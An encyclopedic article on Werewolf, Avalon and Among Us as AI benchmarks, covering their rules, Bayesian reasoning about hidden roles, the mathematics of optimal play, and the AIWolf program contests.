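# Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us as benchmarks for AI

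## How the three games are played and who knows what

Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us are social deduction games, in which players hold secret roles on opposing teams and try to work out one another's roles from what everyone says and does. Werewolf, also called Mafia, is a party game run by a moderator. Avalon is a 2012 card game with a King Arthur theme. Among Us is a 2018 video game in which astronauts carry out repairs while a few of them try to kill the others. In each game, a small team whose members know one another (the informed minority) works secretly against a larger team whose members mostly know only their own role (the uninformed majority).

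In chess, two-player poker and team video games such as Dota, players know from the start who their opponents are. In Avalon, players must cooperate before they know who is on their side, and Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) gave this difference as their reason for choosing the game in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*. Other AI researchers have used the three games to test whether a program can infer hidden roles, persuade, lie and detect lies. Since 2023 the programs have mostly been language models, neural networks that learn to continue text and can therefore take part in the discussion.

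### Werewolf

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student at Moscow State University, devised Mafia in 1986 while teaching high school pupils. He later said he had been sending a couple of students into the hall to agree on a topic, which the rest of the class had to guess from the discussion. He realised that the identities of the students who had made the agreement would be a better secret than the topic.

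His rules were sparse. According to *Variants of Mafia Rules*, a web page by a group that tried them in 1998, the mafiosi wake on the first night only to learn who their partners are. On later nights each picks a victim independently, and somebody dies only if they all pick the same person. There are no special roles, and the players may convict several people in one day.

Andrew Plotkin learned the game at a puzzlers' convention in 1997 and replaced the gangsters with werewolves. His version has two werewolves, one Seer and ordinary villagers, and it alternates between night and day. At night everyone closes their eyes. The moderator calls on the wolves, who open theirs and silently agree on someone to kill. The moderator then calls on the Seer, who points at one player and gets a thumbs-up if that player is a wolf and a thumbs-down if not. In the morning the moderator announces the victim,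 who turns over a role card, leaves the game and may no longer speak. The survivors argue, saying whatever they like, until a majority votes to kill one of them. That player also turns over their card and stops speaking, and another night begins.

The village wins when both wolves are dead. The wolves win at parity, when they equal the other survivors in number. The village can then no longer outvote them, and they keep killing every night.

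Most versions used in research add a Doctor, who protects one player each night. If the Doctor chooses the wolves' target, nobody dies that night. The eight-player game in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) has two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four plain villagers. This line-up comes from Werewolf Arena, a 2024 framework for matches between language models. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) uses seven players, with three plain villagers instead of four.

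Beneath this common outline the details vary, and some of them change what a player can learn:

- **What a death reveals.** Plotkin's dead show their cards. In the game that *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets up, players likewise learn the role of anyone the wolves kill. The moderator in *Even More Deception* (2026) announces a night's death and keeps the role secret. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning* it is the player voted out who leaves without showing a role, so the survivors may not know whether they have just removed a wolf.
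- **How the wolves agree.** Plotkin's wolves can point and nod. *Even More Deception* gives the choice to one wolf alone, since its wolves cannot confer and might never settle on a victim. In the seven-player game one wolf makes a proposal, and the other sees it and decides.
- **The order of speaking and voting.** The seven players speak once each per day, in a fixed order, so whoever goes first cannot answer an accusation that comes later. They then vote simultaneously. The players in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* get two rounds of speech and vote one after another, which gives a late-voting wolf the chance to see that a partner is doomed and join the majority for cover.

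Some later experiments use One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has one night, one discussion and one vote. In the rules given in *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (2024), a Robber and a Troublemaker may swap players' roles during the night. As a result, only the Insomniac, who checks their own role at the end of the night, knows for sure which role they have in the morning.

### Avalon

Nobody dies in Avalon, so all the players take part until the end. Researchers most often use the five-player game, which has three good players and two evil ones. Some papers call the sides Resistance and Spies. The evil players know each other, and one good player, Merlin, also knows which two are evil. One evil player, the Assassin, has a power that is used only at the end.

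The game consists of up to five missions, which the published rules call quests. For each mission, the current leader proposes a team (the five teams have two, three, two, three and three players, in that order). Everyone then votes openly and at the same time to approve or reject the team. If a majority rejects it, the next player becomes leader and proposes a new team. Once a majority approves, each member of the team secretly hands in a card marked success or fail. Good players must hand in success, while evil players may choose either. In the five-player game, one fail card makes the mission fail. The players learn how many fail cards there were, but not who played them.

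Three successful missions bring good close to winning, and three failures give evil the game. Evil also wins if the players reject five proposals in a row within one round. Dized's *The Resistance*, an online rulebook, specifies that this ends the whole game, not just the round. The good players therefore have to accept nearly any fifth proposal.

Only three of the ten possible pairs of players and one of the ten possible trios contain no evil player. Just two of the missions use a pair, so the good side must win at least one three-player mission to reach three successes. To do that, it must either find the one trio with no evil player or benefit from an evil player who chooses not to sabotage the mission, to avoid suspicion.

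After the third successful quest, evil can still win if the Assassin correctly guesses which player is Merlin. The evil players already know which three players are good, so a random guess is right one time in three.

Some games add more characters. Percival, a good player, knows which two players are Merlin and the evil Morgana, but not which is which.

### Among Us

In Among Us, four to fifteen players move around a map, usually a spaceship or a base. Up to three are impostors and the rest are crewmates. Crewmates walk from room to room completing tasks, which are small puzzles such as mending wires. They win by finishing all the tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win by killing until they equal the crewmates in number, or by sabotaging a vital system, such as the oxygen supply, that the crew fails to repair in time.

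Impostors cannot do tasks, but they can pretend to by standing in the right place. PlayStation's *Among Us* page lists fake tasks among their tools. Impostors kill at close range, and in the basic game only they can travel through vents, hidden passages that let a killer turn up far from the body.

In *Among Us*, players see only what is near them. An impostor can shorten the crew's view by cutting the lights, and players can adjust visibility before a game, according to the game's Epic Games Store page. Tasks also get in the way of watching. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a crewmate who is busy solving a maze is not looking at the room. But the crew can win by finishing the tasks, so it has a reason to scatter despite the risk.

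Any living player can call a meeting by reporting a body they find or by pressing an emergency button. Players may talk only during meetings, as Digital Trends' *How to play Among Us* notes. They discuss where everyone was, then vote, and the player with the most votes is ejected through the airlock. Dead crewmates become ghosts, who can still finish their tasks but cannot tell the living anything.

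Language models play a text version of Among Us. *AMONGAGENTS* (2024) turned the map into 14 rooms with two or three possible tasks in each. One is a security room, where a player can check cameras elsewhere. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each model receives a list of the players and tasks in its room and picks from a menu: move, do a task or, for an impostor, kill or enter a vent. During meetings, the only option is to speak. After an ejection, the game announces whether that player was an impostor. In the commercial game, the host can turn this announcement off.

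### The three games side by side

| | Werewolf (with Seer and Doctor) | Avalon (five players) | Among Us |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the hidden minority knows at the start** | Each wolf knows the other wolves | The two evil players know each other, but not which good player is Merlin | Each impostor knows the other impostors |
| **What the ordinary majority knows at the start** | Their own role and the number of wolves | Their own role, and that two of the others are evil | Their own role and the number of impostors |
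| **Good players with extra knowledge** | The Seer starts with none and learns about one player each night; the Doctor knows only whom they protected | Merlin knows both evil players from the start | None |
| **Public actions** | Speeches and day votes | Speeches, team proposals, votes on teams, who went on each mission | Speeches in meetings and the result of the vote; movement and tasks are visible only to players nearby |
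| **Actions that leave only a trace** | The wolves' choice (a death); a successful rescue by the Doctor (a night without a death) | A sabotaged mission (a count of fail cards) | A kill (a body in a particular place) |
| **When players may talk** | By day | At any time | Only in meetings |
| **How the majority wins** | All wolves are dead | Three missions succeed and the Assassin misses Merlin | The crew finishes all tasks or ejects all impostors |
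| **How the minority wins** | Parity | Three missions fail, the table rejects five teams in a row, or the Assassin names Merlin | Parity, or a sabotage that the crew does not repair |

The games differ mainly in where a suspicious player can look for evidence, although the last rows of the table look much alike. On the first day of Werewolf, the village has one death and no record of past behaviour to go on, and almost everything it learns afterwards comes from what people say and how they vote. The choice of victim can be a clue, but the wolves can kill someone whose death casts suspicion on an innocent villager.

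Avalon gives attentive players a formal record of who proposed each team, who approved it, who went on the mission and how many fail cards came back. Players can argue about how to interpret this record, but they can't deny what it contains. The record also lets a program play Avalon reasonably well without talking.

In Among Us, the evidence is testimony about where players were and when. One player might say she was in the reactor room, and another that he was there and did not see her. A crewmate who sees someone climb out of a vent knows, in the basic game, that this player is an impostor, but everyone else at the meeting has only one player's word against another's. A few "visual" tasks, such as a medical scan, play an animation that bystanders can see. Impostors cannot perform tasks, so a crewmate can use a visual task to prove innocence to anyone watching, a kind of proof that Werewolf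 does not have.

### Information sets, beliefs and cheap talk

In game theory, a player's *information set* is all the states of the game that the player cannot tell apart, given what they have seen. In five-player Avalon, for example, there are 60 ways to deal Merlin, the Assassin, one other evil player and two ordinary good players. An ordinary good player sees only their own card, which leaves 24 possible deals. The informed minority has an advantage because each evil player also knows their partner, so only 3 deals remain possible, one for each good player who might be Merlin. Merlin knows who the two evil players are but not which is the Assassin, so 2 remain.

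The number of information sets grows quickly during play because each proposal, vote and mission splits them further. Serrino and colleagues estimate that five-player Avalon has at least 10^56 information sets, more than the number of positions in chess.

An information set lists what is possible. A *belief* adds how likely each possibility is: it assigns a probability to every assignment of roles, and the player revises it as evidence arrives. The revision follows Bayes' rule. Write ρ for an assignment of roles and h for everything that has happened in public so far. Then

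b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × P(h | ρ)

The new probability of a role assignment is proportional to its old probability times the chance that players with those roles would have acted as they did. If an assignment contradicts the record, its probability drops to zero.

Suppose Jon and Kai go on the first mission without Ines, an ordinary good player, and it fails with one fail card. The other two players are Lena and Milo. Before the mission, Ines had six equally likely pairs of evil players to consider. The failure rules out Lena and Milo as the evil pair, because at least one player on the mission must be evil. If the five remaining pairs are equally likely, Jon and Kai each have a 60% chance of being evil, and Lena and Milo each have a 40% chance.

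But if Ines is also convinced that evil players always sabotage, she can rule out Jon and Kai both being evil, because there would have been two fail cards. That leaves four possible pairs, and each of the four players is again 50% likely to be evil. Ines concludes that exactly one of the two who went is evil, and exactly one of the two who stayed. The two calculations use the same public record and differ only in what she assumes about how evil players behave. Every player of these games, human or machine, has to make some assumption of this kind.

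If Jon is good, he knows much more than Ines. He played success, so he knows that Kai is evil. He can say so, but Kai can say the same about him, and the other players cannot check either claim.

Economists call such statements *cheap talk* because they carry no direct penalty for the speaker and bind nobody. Serrino and colleagues note that human games of Avalon are full of it, but they left it out of their own program. The rules of these games limit what players can prove. Avalon players may lie freely about their cards, but Dized notes that they may never show a card or even describe its picture, because proof would remove "the possibility of tricking other players". Plotkin's Werewolf has the same ban for living players.

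Although players can claim anything, their claims are still useful evidence because others remember them and later events can contradict them. Werewolf has only one Seer, so when two players claim the role, at least one is lying. In Avalon, votes are stronger evidence than speeches because they affect the game. An evil player who rejects a team with an evil member in order to look good may block a mission that the evil side wanted to go ahead.

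### The dilemma of the informed good player

The Seer and Merlin have what their side needs most, and both put themselves in danger by sharing it.

A Seer who finds a wolf on the first night can announce it in the morning. If the village believes the announcement, it votes out the wolf, but the surviving wolf will very probably kill the Seer the following night unless the Doctor protects them. A Seer who keeps quiet can go on collecting results, but may be killed or voted out before sharing them. A common compromise is to cast suspicion on the wolf without explaining why. This is less persuasive, since anyone can voice a suspicion, and the Seer's confidence may still reveal their role to a wolf.

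Merlin's position is worse than the Seer's in one respect. The village can still use a dead Seer's information to win, but if the Assassin identifies Merlin, the good side loses despite its three successful missions. University of Idaho Library's *The Resistance. Avalon* entry includes the game's own description, in which Merlin must speak of the evil players "only in riddles". Kotaku Australia's *A Guide To The Best Party Game, Resistance* describes the role this way: "You have all the knowledge, but not all of the power."

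Merlin shares information through votes and hints, but has to make some deliberate mistakes, because a player who rejects every team with an evil member and approves every all-good team is easy for the Assassin to spot. The ordinary good players can help by sounding better informed than they are, so that the Assassin has more than one plausible candidate. They also need to recognise good advice and follow it without revealing who gave it.

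Among Us has no such role. The nearest equivalent is a crewmate who has witnessed a kill. Players cannot talk until somebody calls a meeting, so the witness must reach a body or the emergency button while the killer has a strong reason to kill again.

### A false Seer

In an invented example, seven people play Werewolf, and players show their role cards when they die. Dov and Elif are the wolves, Bram is the Seer, Gwen is the Doctor, and Ada, Cora and Femi are plain villagers. On the first night, Gwen guards someone other than Femi, and the wolves kill Femi. Bram inspects Ada and learns that she is not a wolf.

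In the morning, Femi's card shows a villager. Dov speaks first and says that he is the Seer, that he inspected Cora, and that she is a wolf. If Bram keeps his role hidden, Cora will probably die because of a lie, so he says that he is the real Seer and that Ada is innocent.

Cora knows the accusation is false, so she knows Dov is not an honest Seer. She cannot prove it, because she can only deny being a wolf, and a wolf would do the same.

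Bram holds the Seer's card, so he also knows that Dov is lying. Villagers may lie too, but a villager would have little reason to, so Bram can be nearly sure that Dov is a wolf. He still has no idea who the second wolf is.

Elif knows who both wolves are, so she knows that Dov's story is invented. Once Bram has spoken, she can also be fairly confident that he is the Seer. The lie has therefore helped the wolves even if nobody believes it, because it has led the Seer to reveal himself.

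Ada has the hardest job. The five other living players are two wolves, a Seer, a Doctor and a villager, which makes 60 possible arrangements. She assumes that one of the two claimants is the real Seer and is telling the truth, and that the other is a wolf. If Dov is the Seer, then Bram and Cora are the wolves, and Elif and Gwen are the Doctor and the villager in either order, which gives 2 arrangements. If Bram is the Seer, then Dov is a wolf and his partner is Cora, Elif or Gwen. The remaining two players are the Doctor and the villager in either order, which gives 6 arrangements. By that count, the odds are three to one that Bram is the Seer. If Ada thinks that a wolf would never accuse his own partner, she can rule out Cora as Dov's partner, and the odds fall to two to one.

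She has little reason to trust Bram just because he was right about her. A wolf knows who the other wolf is, so he can vouch for any villager without risk of being wrong.

Gwen is in a similar position to Ada, except that Bram has not vouched for her. Suppose Dov is the better talker and both women believe him. The players vote Cora out, four to two, and her card shows she was a villager. Ada and Gwen then know that Dov lied and that Bram is almost certainly the Seer. But only five players are left, two of them wolves, and any death that night would leave as many wolves as villagers. The village survives only if Gwen guesses which of the three remaining villagers the wolves will attack. If she does, the three villagers can vote Dov out the next day.

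Under the voting rule in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Cora's role would have stayed hidden. Ada and Gwen would start the night unsure whether they had killed a wolf, and Gwen would have to decide whether Bram was worth protecting.

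## What mathematics says about optimal play, from 2006

In the false-Seer example, Ada had to weigh Dov's story against Bram's. This would not have helped in a village with no Seer and with wolves who never slip when they lie, because no discussion would serve that village better than drawing lots to choose whom to eliminate. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel proved this in *Mafia* (2008), which first circulated in 2006. The idea dates from a 2004 symposium where Mossel moderated a large game.

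### Drawing lots

Their game has R players, M of whom are mafia. It starts with a day phase, and when the players vote someone out, they learn which side that person was on. Players care only about whether their side wins, so they are willing to be eliminated if that helps it.

If there are no detectives (the paper's name for Seers), the citizens' best strategy is a daily lottery:

1. Each living player picks a whole number at random, from 0 up to one less than the number of players alive.
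2. All of them reveal their numbers at the same moment, for instance by holding up writing pads.
3. They add the numbers, divide by the number of players alive and keep the remainder, which points to one player on a numbered list.
4. Everyone votes for that player.

If even one player picks a number at random, the result is random whatever the others write, so the mafia cannot steer it. While the citizens are in the majority, their votes also ensure that the chosen player is eliminated. The players must reveal their numbers at the same time, because a mafioso who went last could pick the number that selects a citizen.

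The lottery guarantees the citizens a random victim, and they cannot do better. Whatever plan they use, even one involving questions, accusations and past votes, every mafioso can follow it too, behaving exactly as a citizen would until the mafia have a majority, so the plan picks out a mafioso no more often than chance would.

This result assumes that the mafia lie perfectly. A mafioso who forgets an earlier claim or defends a partner too warmly gives the citizens evidence that the lottery doesn't use. In a game without special roles, discussion helps the citizens only to the extent that the mafia make mistakes.

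### Why a small mafia is enough

If both sides play optimally, the outcome depends only on luck and the number of players on each side. Braverman and colleagues showed that the two sides have comparable chances when the number of mafiosi is about √R, where R is the total number of players. The mafia almost always win if their number is a large multiple of √R and almost always lose if it is a small fraction of √R. In simulations, the game was even at about 0.643 × √R, or some 64 mafiosi among 10,000 players.

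The proof follows the quantity M(M−1)/R from one day to the next. It is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its value now. A day and a night remove two players, and the day's victim is a mafioso with probability M/R. The expected next value is therefore

(M/R) × (M−1)(M−2)/(R−2) + ((R−M)/R) × M(M−1)/(R−2)

Both terms share the factor M(M−1)/(R(R−2)). What remains is (M−2) + (R−M), which is R−2, so the sum comes to M(M−1)/R again.

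If the mafia is much smaller than √R, this quantity starts near zero and on average stays there. When the mafia makes up half of the surviving players, the quantity is about a quarter of the number of survivors. Unless very few players are left, that is far from zero, so a small mafia can only rarely grow to half. For a large mafia, the proof uses a second quantity whose expected value never falls while the mafia are neither very few nor in the majority.

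Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, objected that the theorem does not establish the square-root rule, and built a counterexample. The counterexample lets the theorem's bounds vary with R, however, whereas Braverman and colleagues' bounds depend only on the ratio of M to √R, so the objection fails. Yao's own bounds are more useful, because they apply to games of a definite size. With at most k mafiosi, the mafia's chance of winning lies between

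(√(2k−2)/k) × M/√R and R^(1/100) × M/√R

For two mafiosi among 100 players, the bounds put the mafia's chance of winning between 14% and 21%. The lower bound weakens as the number of mafiosi grows. For a thousand mafiosi among a million players, it is only about 4%, even though the game should be close to even at that size.

### What one detective changes

Without a detective, the number of mafia needed for an even game grows with the square root of the number of players. With one detective, it grows in proportion to the number of players. Braverman and colleagues proved that if the mafia are a fixed share of the players, below one in 49, both sides keep a real chance of winning however large the game becomes. As that share approaches zero, so does the mafia's chance of winning.

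The detective helps more by identifying innocent players than by finding mafiosi. An average detective lives long enough to find only about half of the mafiosi, and in a large game the other half would still far exceed the square root of the number of players left.

In a game with 10,000 players, 100 of them mafiosi, the mafia would be favourites if there were no detective. The detective keeps quiet for 1,000 rounds, checking people at random while the village picks whom to vote out by lottery, and has about an 80% chance of surviving that long. By then the detective can expect to have identified nearly 800 living citizens. The detective sends each of them the list in an encrypted message, then asks the village to vote the detective out. The death reveals the detective's role, so the people on the list know that the list is genuine. From then on, they agree in secret on someone outside the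 list to vote out. They outnumber the mafia several times over, so they can outvote it in an anonymous ballot, and the other citizens follow the result.

The imitation argument fails here because the mafia cannot fake everything. A mafioso can claim to be the detective, but the village votes out everyone who makes that claim, in the order they made it, and a false detective's death exposes the lie.

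The strategy needs private messages and anonymous ballots. Braverman and colleagues also gave a version that works in the open. The detective waits until more than half of the living players are known to be innocent, publishes their names, and then dies to prove the list is true. This version's guaranteed chance of success is much lower, just over one in 108 when the mafia make up less than one player in 72.

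### Eight players and two wolves

The square-root rule concerns large crowds. For a normal table, Wang (2024), in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, gives a recursion that yields exact chances. Suppose eight people play with two wolves and no special roles, starting at night, and the village votes by lottery. Write w(n, m) for the wolves' chance of winning when n players are alive, m of them are wolves, and night is about to fall. The night's kill leaves n−1 voters, so

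w(n, m) = ((n−1−m)/(n−1)) × w(n−2, m) + (m/(n−1)) × w(n−2, m−1)

The first term covers a vote that hits a villager and the second a vote that hits a wolf. The value is 1 once the wolves make up at least half of the players, and 0 when no wolves are left. Working up from the smallest case:

- **w(4, 1) = 2/3.** After the night there are three players and one wolf. The vote misses the wolf two times in three, and the wolf then has parity.
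- **w(6, 1) = 8/15.** Five players vote and miss the lone wolf with probability 4/5, which leads to the previous case: 4/5 × 2/3.
- **w(6, 2) = 13/15.** Five players vote. With probability 3/5 they hit a villager and the wolves win at once. With probability 2/5 they hit a wolf, and the other still wins two times in three: 3/5 + 2/5 × 2/3.
- **w(8, 2) = 27/35.** Seven players vote. They hit a villager with probability 5/7 and a wolf with probability 2/7: 5/7 × 13/15 + 2/7 × 8/15 = 81/105.

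If nobody shows any skill, the wolves win about 77% of the time. A measured win rate for wolves means little without this baseline for the same line-up.

Wang also used simulations to estimate how much a Seer helps the village, under an "honesty rule" that forbids anyone else from claiming the role. In a game again with eight players, made up of five villagers, a Seer and two wolves, the village wins 47% of the time if the Seer reveals everything in the second round, compared with 23% when there is no Seer. The honesty rule removes the problem Ada faced. Without it, a wolf can contradict the Seer, so the role may be worth less. Wang set aside Braverman and colleagues' detective strategy because players in ordinary games often can't talk privately or learn the role of someone voted out.

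### When the wolves break the protocol

The villagers need their majority to enforce the lottery. Wang noticed that if play continues when the two sides are equal in number, the wolves can do better by not following the lottery, and called the improved strategy "random strategy +".

Suppose two wolves and two villagers are about to vote. If the lottery picks a villager, the wolves vote as agreed and win. If it picks a wolf, both wolves vote for the same villager instead. The vote is tied two against two, and a random draw decides it. This exposes both wolves but gives them an even chance of winning immediately. If the draw eliminates a wolf, the other kills a villager that night and faces the last villager in another tied vote, again with an even chance of winning.

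The wolves now lose only if the lottery and both draws go against them, which happens one time in eight. Their chance of winning is therefore 7/8, up from 3/4 if they had obeyed the lottery.

Under the parity rule that most research versions use, the wolves have already won at two against two, so the trick is useless. The trick also makes no difference in the eight-player example under either rule, because the number of voters is always odd and so the sides are never equal at a vote.

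The mafia's chance of winning can depend heavily on whether the game ends when mafiosi and citizens are equal in number. In Piotr Migdał's *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (2010), play continues at equality, and a lone mafioso among four players, starting by day, wins 37.5% of games. Under the parity rule, which gives the mafia the win at equality, the same mafioso wins 75%. Migdał also found that adding citizens can hurt their side, since in his model a lone mafioso among nine players wins about 41% of games.

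A more practical weakness is that many groups cannot reveal numbers simultaneously. If each villager votes at random instead, the wolves can all vote for the same villager, and nobody can tell this from coincidence. Knight (2026), in *Vote-Left*, studied the problem in *The Traitors*, a television version of Werewolf in which the Traitors are the wolves and the Faithful are the villagers. Knight's solution is for each player to vote for the next survivor in an agreed order, such as alphabetical. Everybody then receives one vote, and the random tie-break chooses the victim. The Faithful can see who votes differently and vote that player out the next day. Near the end, when two more deaths could give the Traitors parity, this punishment would come too late, so the Faithful go back to voting at random.

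A seven-player game with two Traitors that starts by day is in the same position as the eight-player village after its first night. The Traitors win 77% of games if nobody colludes, 90% if they collude while the other players vote individually at random, and 83% under Knight's scheme.

### An equilibrium for teams that do not know themselves

Each of these results depends on an argument specific to one game. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of optimal play for games in which an informed minority hides among the other players.

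The usual definition of optimal play, Nash equilibrium, requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. That is too weak for a team, because it ignores what the members could gain by changing together. Wang points out that even in a game with a Seer, there is an equilibrium in which everyone ignores whatever the Seer reveals. No villager gains by being the only one to listen, and the Seer gains nothing by speaking, even though the village would do much better if all its members changed strategy together.

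For teams with known members, theorists use the *team max-min equilibrium* instead. One team chooses the joint strategy that does best against an opposing team that knows the strategy and makes its best reply. Carminati and colleagues adapted this to hidden teams by splitting each player into two personalities, one who plays if the card is good and one who plays if it is evil. Five-player Avalon then becomes a game between ten personalities whose teams are fixed and publicly known. A player's two personalities share a seat, so the others see what that seat does but not which personality is acting. A *hidden-role equilibrium* is a team max-min equilibrium of this split game. In Avalon, the game's *value* is the good side's chance of winning at that equilibrium.

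The good side has to commit to its strategy first, and the evil side knows that strategy when choosing its own. Carminati and colleagues show that the reverse order would expose the evil players. If they committed first, the good side could choose a long random passphrase that they had not planned for, and every good player could say it in the opening round. Anyone who failed to say it would be evil. Because the good side commits first, evil players can imitate good ones, as the mafia do in Braverman and colleagues' proof.

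A small asymmetry in the cards can have the same effect as a passphrase. In a game where two good players and one evil player must elect a good player by majority vote, the good side can win at most two-thirds of the time if the evil player imitates the others. But if one good card is marked A and the other B, and both good players announce their letters, the good side always wins. If the evil player also says A, the only player who said B must be good, and vice versa. If the evil player says neither letter, both of the others are good. Carminati and colleagues note that the ordinary good cards in a typical Avalon deck do differ, but that players by strong convention do not exploit this.

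### Replacing a trusted referee with cryptography

To compute an equilibrium, Carminati and colleagues imagine a mediator, a trusted extra player who is always good. Each good player privately tells the mediator everything they know. The mediator recommends an action to every player, and the good players obey. Evil players may lie to the mediator, but they must send reports that a good player could have sent, since any other report would expose them. The game then reduces to a two-player contest that standard methods can solve, between the mediator and a single adversary who controls the evil players.

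Real games have no mediator, but the players can simulate one with *secure multi-party computation*, a family of cryptographic protocols in which several people compute a result from their private inputs and each learns only their own output. The players divide the mediator's memory into shares, so a majority can reconstruct it but a minority learns nothing from its shares. The good players can run these protocols without knowing who the other good players are. As long as good players outnumber evil ones, the evil side cannot read the mediator's secrets or make the computation fail, except with negligible probability.

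This yields an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree, under four conditions:

- the number of players is fixed;
- each pair of players has a private channel, alongside a public one;
- evil players make up less than half of the table;
- the evil players act as one, sharing everything they see.

Without private channels, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. If the evil players cannot coordinate perfectly, the problem becomes hard in a related sense, even with private channels.

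### The value of Avalon

Avalon's full game tree is far too large even for a polynomial algorithm, so Carminati and colleagues shrank it without changing the game's value. They proved, for instance, that the mediator can dictate who goes on each mission, because every good player votes for the mediator's choice and the evil players cannot block it. In the five-player game, they could also treat the two-player missions as automatic successes, so the good side needs only one success from the three missions with three players. They first found approximate solutions to the reduced games with a form of counterfactual regret minimization, which improves a strategy through repeated simulated play, and then solved the games exactly by linear programming.

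The table gives the good side's chance of winning when both sides play optimally. Mordred is an evil player whom Merlin cannot see.

| Special characters | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/10 (30.0%) | 1/3 (33.3%) |
| Merlin | 2/3 (66.7%) | 3/4 (75.0%) |
| Merlin and Mordred | 731/1782 (41.0%) | 6543/12464 (52.5%) |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 5/18 (27.8%) | 99/340 (29.1%) |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 67/120 (55.8%) | Too large to solve |

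The values in the first two rows match those Paul Christiano had worked out by hand in 2018. The five-player values are easy to explain. Without Merlin, the evil players imitate good ones, and the good side has three attempts to find the only all-good trio among the ten possible trios. With Merlin, the good side always completes its three missions. Evil players can also claim to be Merlin, but there are at most three claimants, and three missions are enough to test the trio each one names. The evil side can then win only by guessing who Merlin is, with a one-in-three chance of being right.

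Mordred hurts the good side in two ways. In the five-player game, the good side's chance of completing three missions falls from 100% to 67%, and when it does complete them, the evil side identifies Merlin 39% of the time. Adding Percival and Morgana raises the good side's chance of completing three missions to 90% but barely changes how often the evil side then identifies Merlin.

In the game with two Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing about who is evil, yet the good side wins almost 28% of games, more than the expected 3/10 × 2/3, or 20%. Merlin's card still helps because it identifies one player as good. In the equilibrium, the evil players do not claim to be Merlin, so the mediator hears from a single claimant, A. The mediator labels the others B, C, D and E at random and sends ABC, then ABD, then ABE. Six of the ten trios contain A, so each attempt has a one-in-six chance of being right.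 If ABC succeeds, the evil side has three candidates for Merlin. If a later trio succeeds, the evil side knows that Merlin is A or B, because only they were in every trio sent. The good side's chance of winning is therefore 1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/18.

### Optimal play without conversation

In these solutions, players exchange random numbers, encrypted lists and shares of a secret instead of trying to persuade each other, and charm has no effect on players who follow the protocol. Carminati and colleagues conclude that optimal communication in hidden-role games is unlikely to resemble natural language. If so, playing well and talking well are different skills, and a system could in principle reach the values in the table with no social ability.

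One objection is that nobody plays this way. Carminati and colleagues accept that people often have to speak in public and cannot reasonably run cryptographic protocols at the table. Awkward fractions such as 731/1782 also lead them to suspect that people could not understand most of the equilibrium strategies. The language models in the experiments they cite also speak plain human language. For games with only public talk, Carminati and colleagues do not know whether any procedure could compute the value in finite time.

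The figures still limit ordinary play. Players who have private channels can choose not to use them, so open talk cannot guarantee the good side a higher win rate than the table shows. With Merlin and five players, that rate is at most two-thirds against a perfect evil team. The good side may win more often against fallible opponents, but only because of their mistakes.

*The Traitors* gives a rough idea of how much such mistakes affect results when people play. Of the 89 seasons Knight counted that one side won outright, the Traitors won 54, or 61%. In a model where everyone votes at random, they would win between 62.5% and 86.4% of the time, depending on the number of players and Traitors at the start. Knight thinks it plausible that the Faithful learn something from discussion. The comparison is loose because the model leaves out the show's recruitment of new Traitors and its special final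 round.

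## Programmed Werewolf players and records of human games, from 2010

Drawing lots is the best plan for a village without a Seer only if the wolves lie perfectly. Real wolves make mistakes, which researchers tried to find and use in two ways. Researchers in Japan organised contests between programs that play Werewolf. Other researchers searched recordings and transcripts of human games for signs of lying.

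### A contest for programs that lie

In *AI Wolf Contest* (2017), Toriumi, Osawa and colleagues proposed Werewolf as a standard problem for AI, as chess and Go had been. Unlike those games, Werewolf requires players to persuade others and hide information from them. They also doubted that the game has a stable best strategy, because wolves will copy any behaviour that marks a player as a villager. Following the model of RoboCup, the robot football competition, they published a common platform, let anyone enter a program and released the finalists' code for later entrants to build on.

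Players in the contest, called AIWolf, communicate in a small artificial language. The organisers based it on a Japanese bulletin board where people played Werewolf by posting messages. The board allowed villagers only 20 messages a day, so players had developed a shorthand, such as "CO" ("coming out") for announcing a role. Ten message types were enough to express half of what people wrote there. With these a program can:

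- claim a role, or say which role it suspects another player of having;
- report what it learned or did at night;
- announce its vote;
- agree or disagree with an earlier message;
- skip a turn or end its discussion for the day.

Dov's lie in the false-Seer example takes two messages in this language, one claiming the Seer role and one reporting that Cora is a wolf. The protocol had 23 message types by the time AIWolf (2023) published the rules for its fifth contest.

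The contests use several combinations of roles. The Bodyguard is another name for the Doctor, and the Medium learns which side a voted-out player was on. The Possessed is a human who wins if the wolves win. The wolves do not know who the Possessed is, and a Seer who checks the Possessed sees a human.

| | Five players | Nine players (2026) | Thirteen players (2025) | Fifteen players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
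| Villagers | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Seer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bodyguard | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Werewolves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Possessed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The protocol contests use the five- and fifteen-player games. Under the 2023 rules, nobody learns a dead player's role. The same programs play each other 100 times in a row and may save data between games, so a program can learn how a particular rival behaves as a werewolf.

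### Estimating roles and claiming to be the Seer

In *Simulation of the Werewolf Game using Action Probability*, Hirata, Inaba and colleagues counted how often human players chose each action in a given situation and built agents that acted with the same frequencies. A program with such frequencies for each role can also use them in Bayes' rule, as the probability that a player with that role would have acted as observed. *A Novel Weighted Ensemble Learning Based Agent for the Werewolf Game* (2022) describes an agent that learns from the other programs rather than from human players. It trains several models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions with unequal weights.

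The rules of the five-player game largely determine when to claim the Seer role. The game lasts at most two votes. If the first vote misses the wolf and the wolf then kills at random, a Seer who has kept quiet has only an even chance of being alive for the second vote, so there is a strong case for claiming on the first day.

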